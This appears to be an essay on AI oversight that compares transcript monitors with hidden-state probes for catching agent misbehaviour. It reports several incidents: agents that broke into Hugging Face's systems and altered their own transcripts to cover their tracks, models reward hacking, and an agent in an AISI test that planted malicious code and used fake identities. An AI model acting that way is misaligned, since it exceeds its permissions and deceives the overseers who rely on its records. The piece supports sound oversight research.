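Outside investigators can read transcripts if a developer shares them, but reading hidden states requires access to the model itself. In July 2026, AI agents that were running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in. They had about 1,300 transcripts but could not query the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either.

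The transcripts were imperfect evidence because the agents had looked for ways to edit or delete them, and METR found successful small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry argues that investigators therefore needed to see inside the model. Later edits to the transcripts would not have changed hidden states recorded at the time. Investigators can recompute hidden states afterwards only if someone has kept the model, and if the transcript was altered, they get the hidden states for the altered text.

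OpenAI says that its monitor for written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running, so the incident doesn't show that a hidden-state monitor would have worked better than a text monitor. Henry also cites Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which thinks most existing techniques struggle with large agents and long reasoning. Either kind of monitor has to cover the systems that a developer's staff run internally as well as its public products.

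In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators gain access by working within a developer, where they would test specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal deployment and would detect an agent running without authorisation. Their organisation, Apollo Research, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

With anchored probes, an overseer might also be able to train a probe on an open model and give it to the developer to run, so the developer would not have to hand over its weights. But given the failure on GPT-OSS, the overseer could not assume the probe works on the developer's model and would need to test it there on labelled data. The overseer would also have to trust the scores the developer reports.

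### Reliability and intent

A monitor can improve reliability as long as it predicts failures well enough for someone to act on them. A probe that detects invented dates is useful even if nobody knows why the model produced them. Claiming that a model intends to deceive requires stronger evidence, because the same output could come from a mistake, a misunderstanding or a deliberate plan.

The deployed misuse probes detect users who want help with attacks, and the high-stakes probes classify the situation a conversation is about, so neither addresses this question. Goodfire's probes come closer, and the company writes that models "know" when they are reward hacking. To interpret the probe's direction, Goodfire looked for passages of internet text that strongly activate it. One describes manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests, and another describes a program that cheated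 by hiding information it would need later.

These passages are good evidence that the direction represents the idea of gaming a measure, but a model that reads either passage is not cheating. A strong signal during a coding task could mean that the model is exploiting the tests, that it considered doing so and decided against it, or that it opened a file about test exploits. Telling these apart requires runs in which the model encounters an exploit but solves the task honestly.

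An agent's actions can justify intervening before anyone knows what it intended. In a test by AISI, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to influence the project's maintainer. Standard security monitoring caught it, according to the forum post *Rogue AI agents*. Stopping the agent did not require reading its hidden states, though doing so might help investigators work out what led to the attempt.
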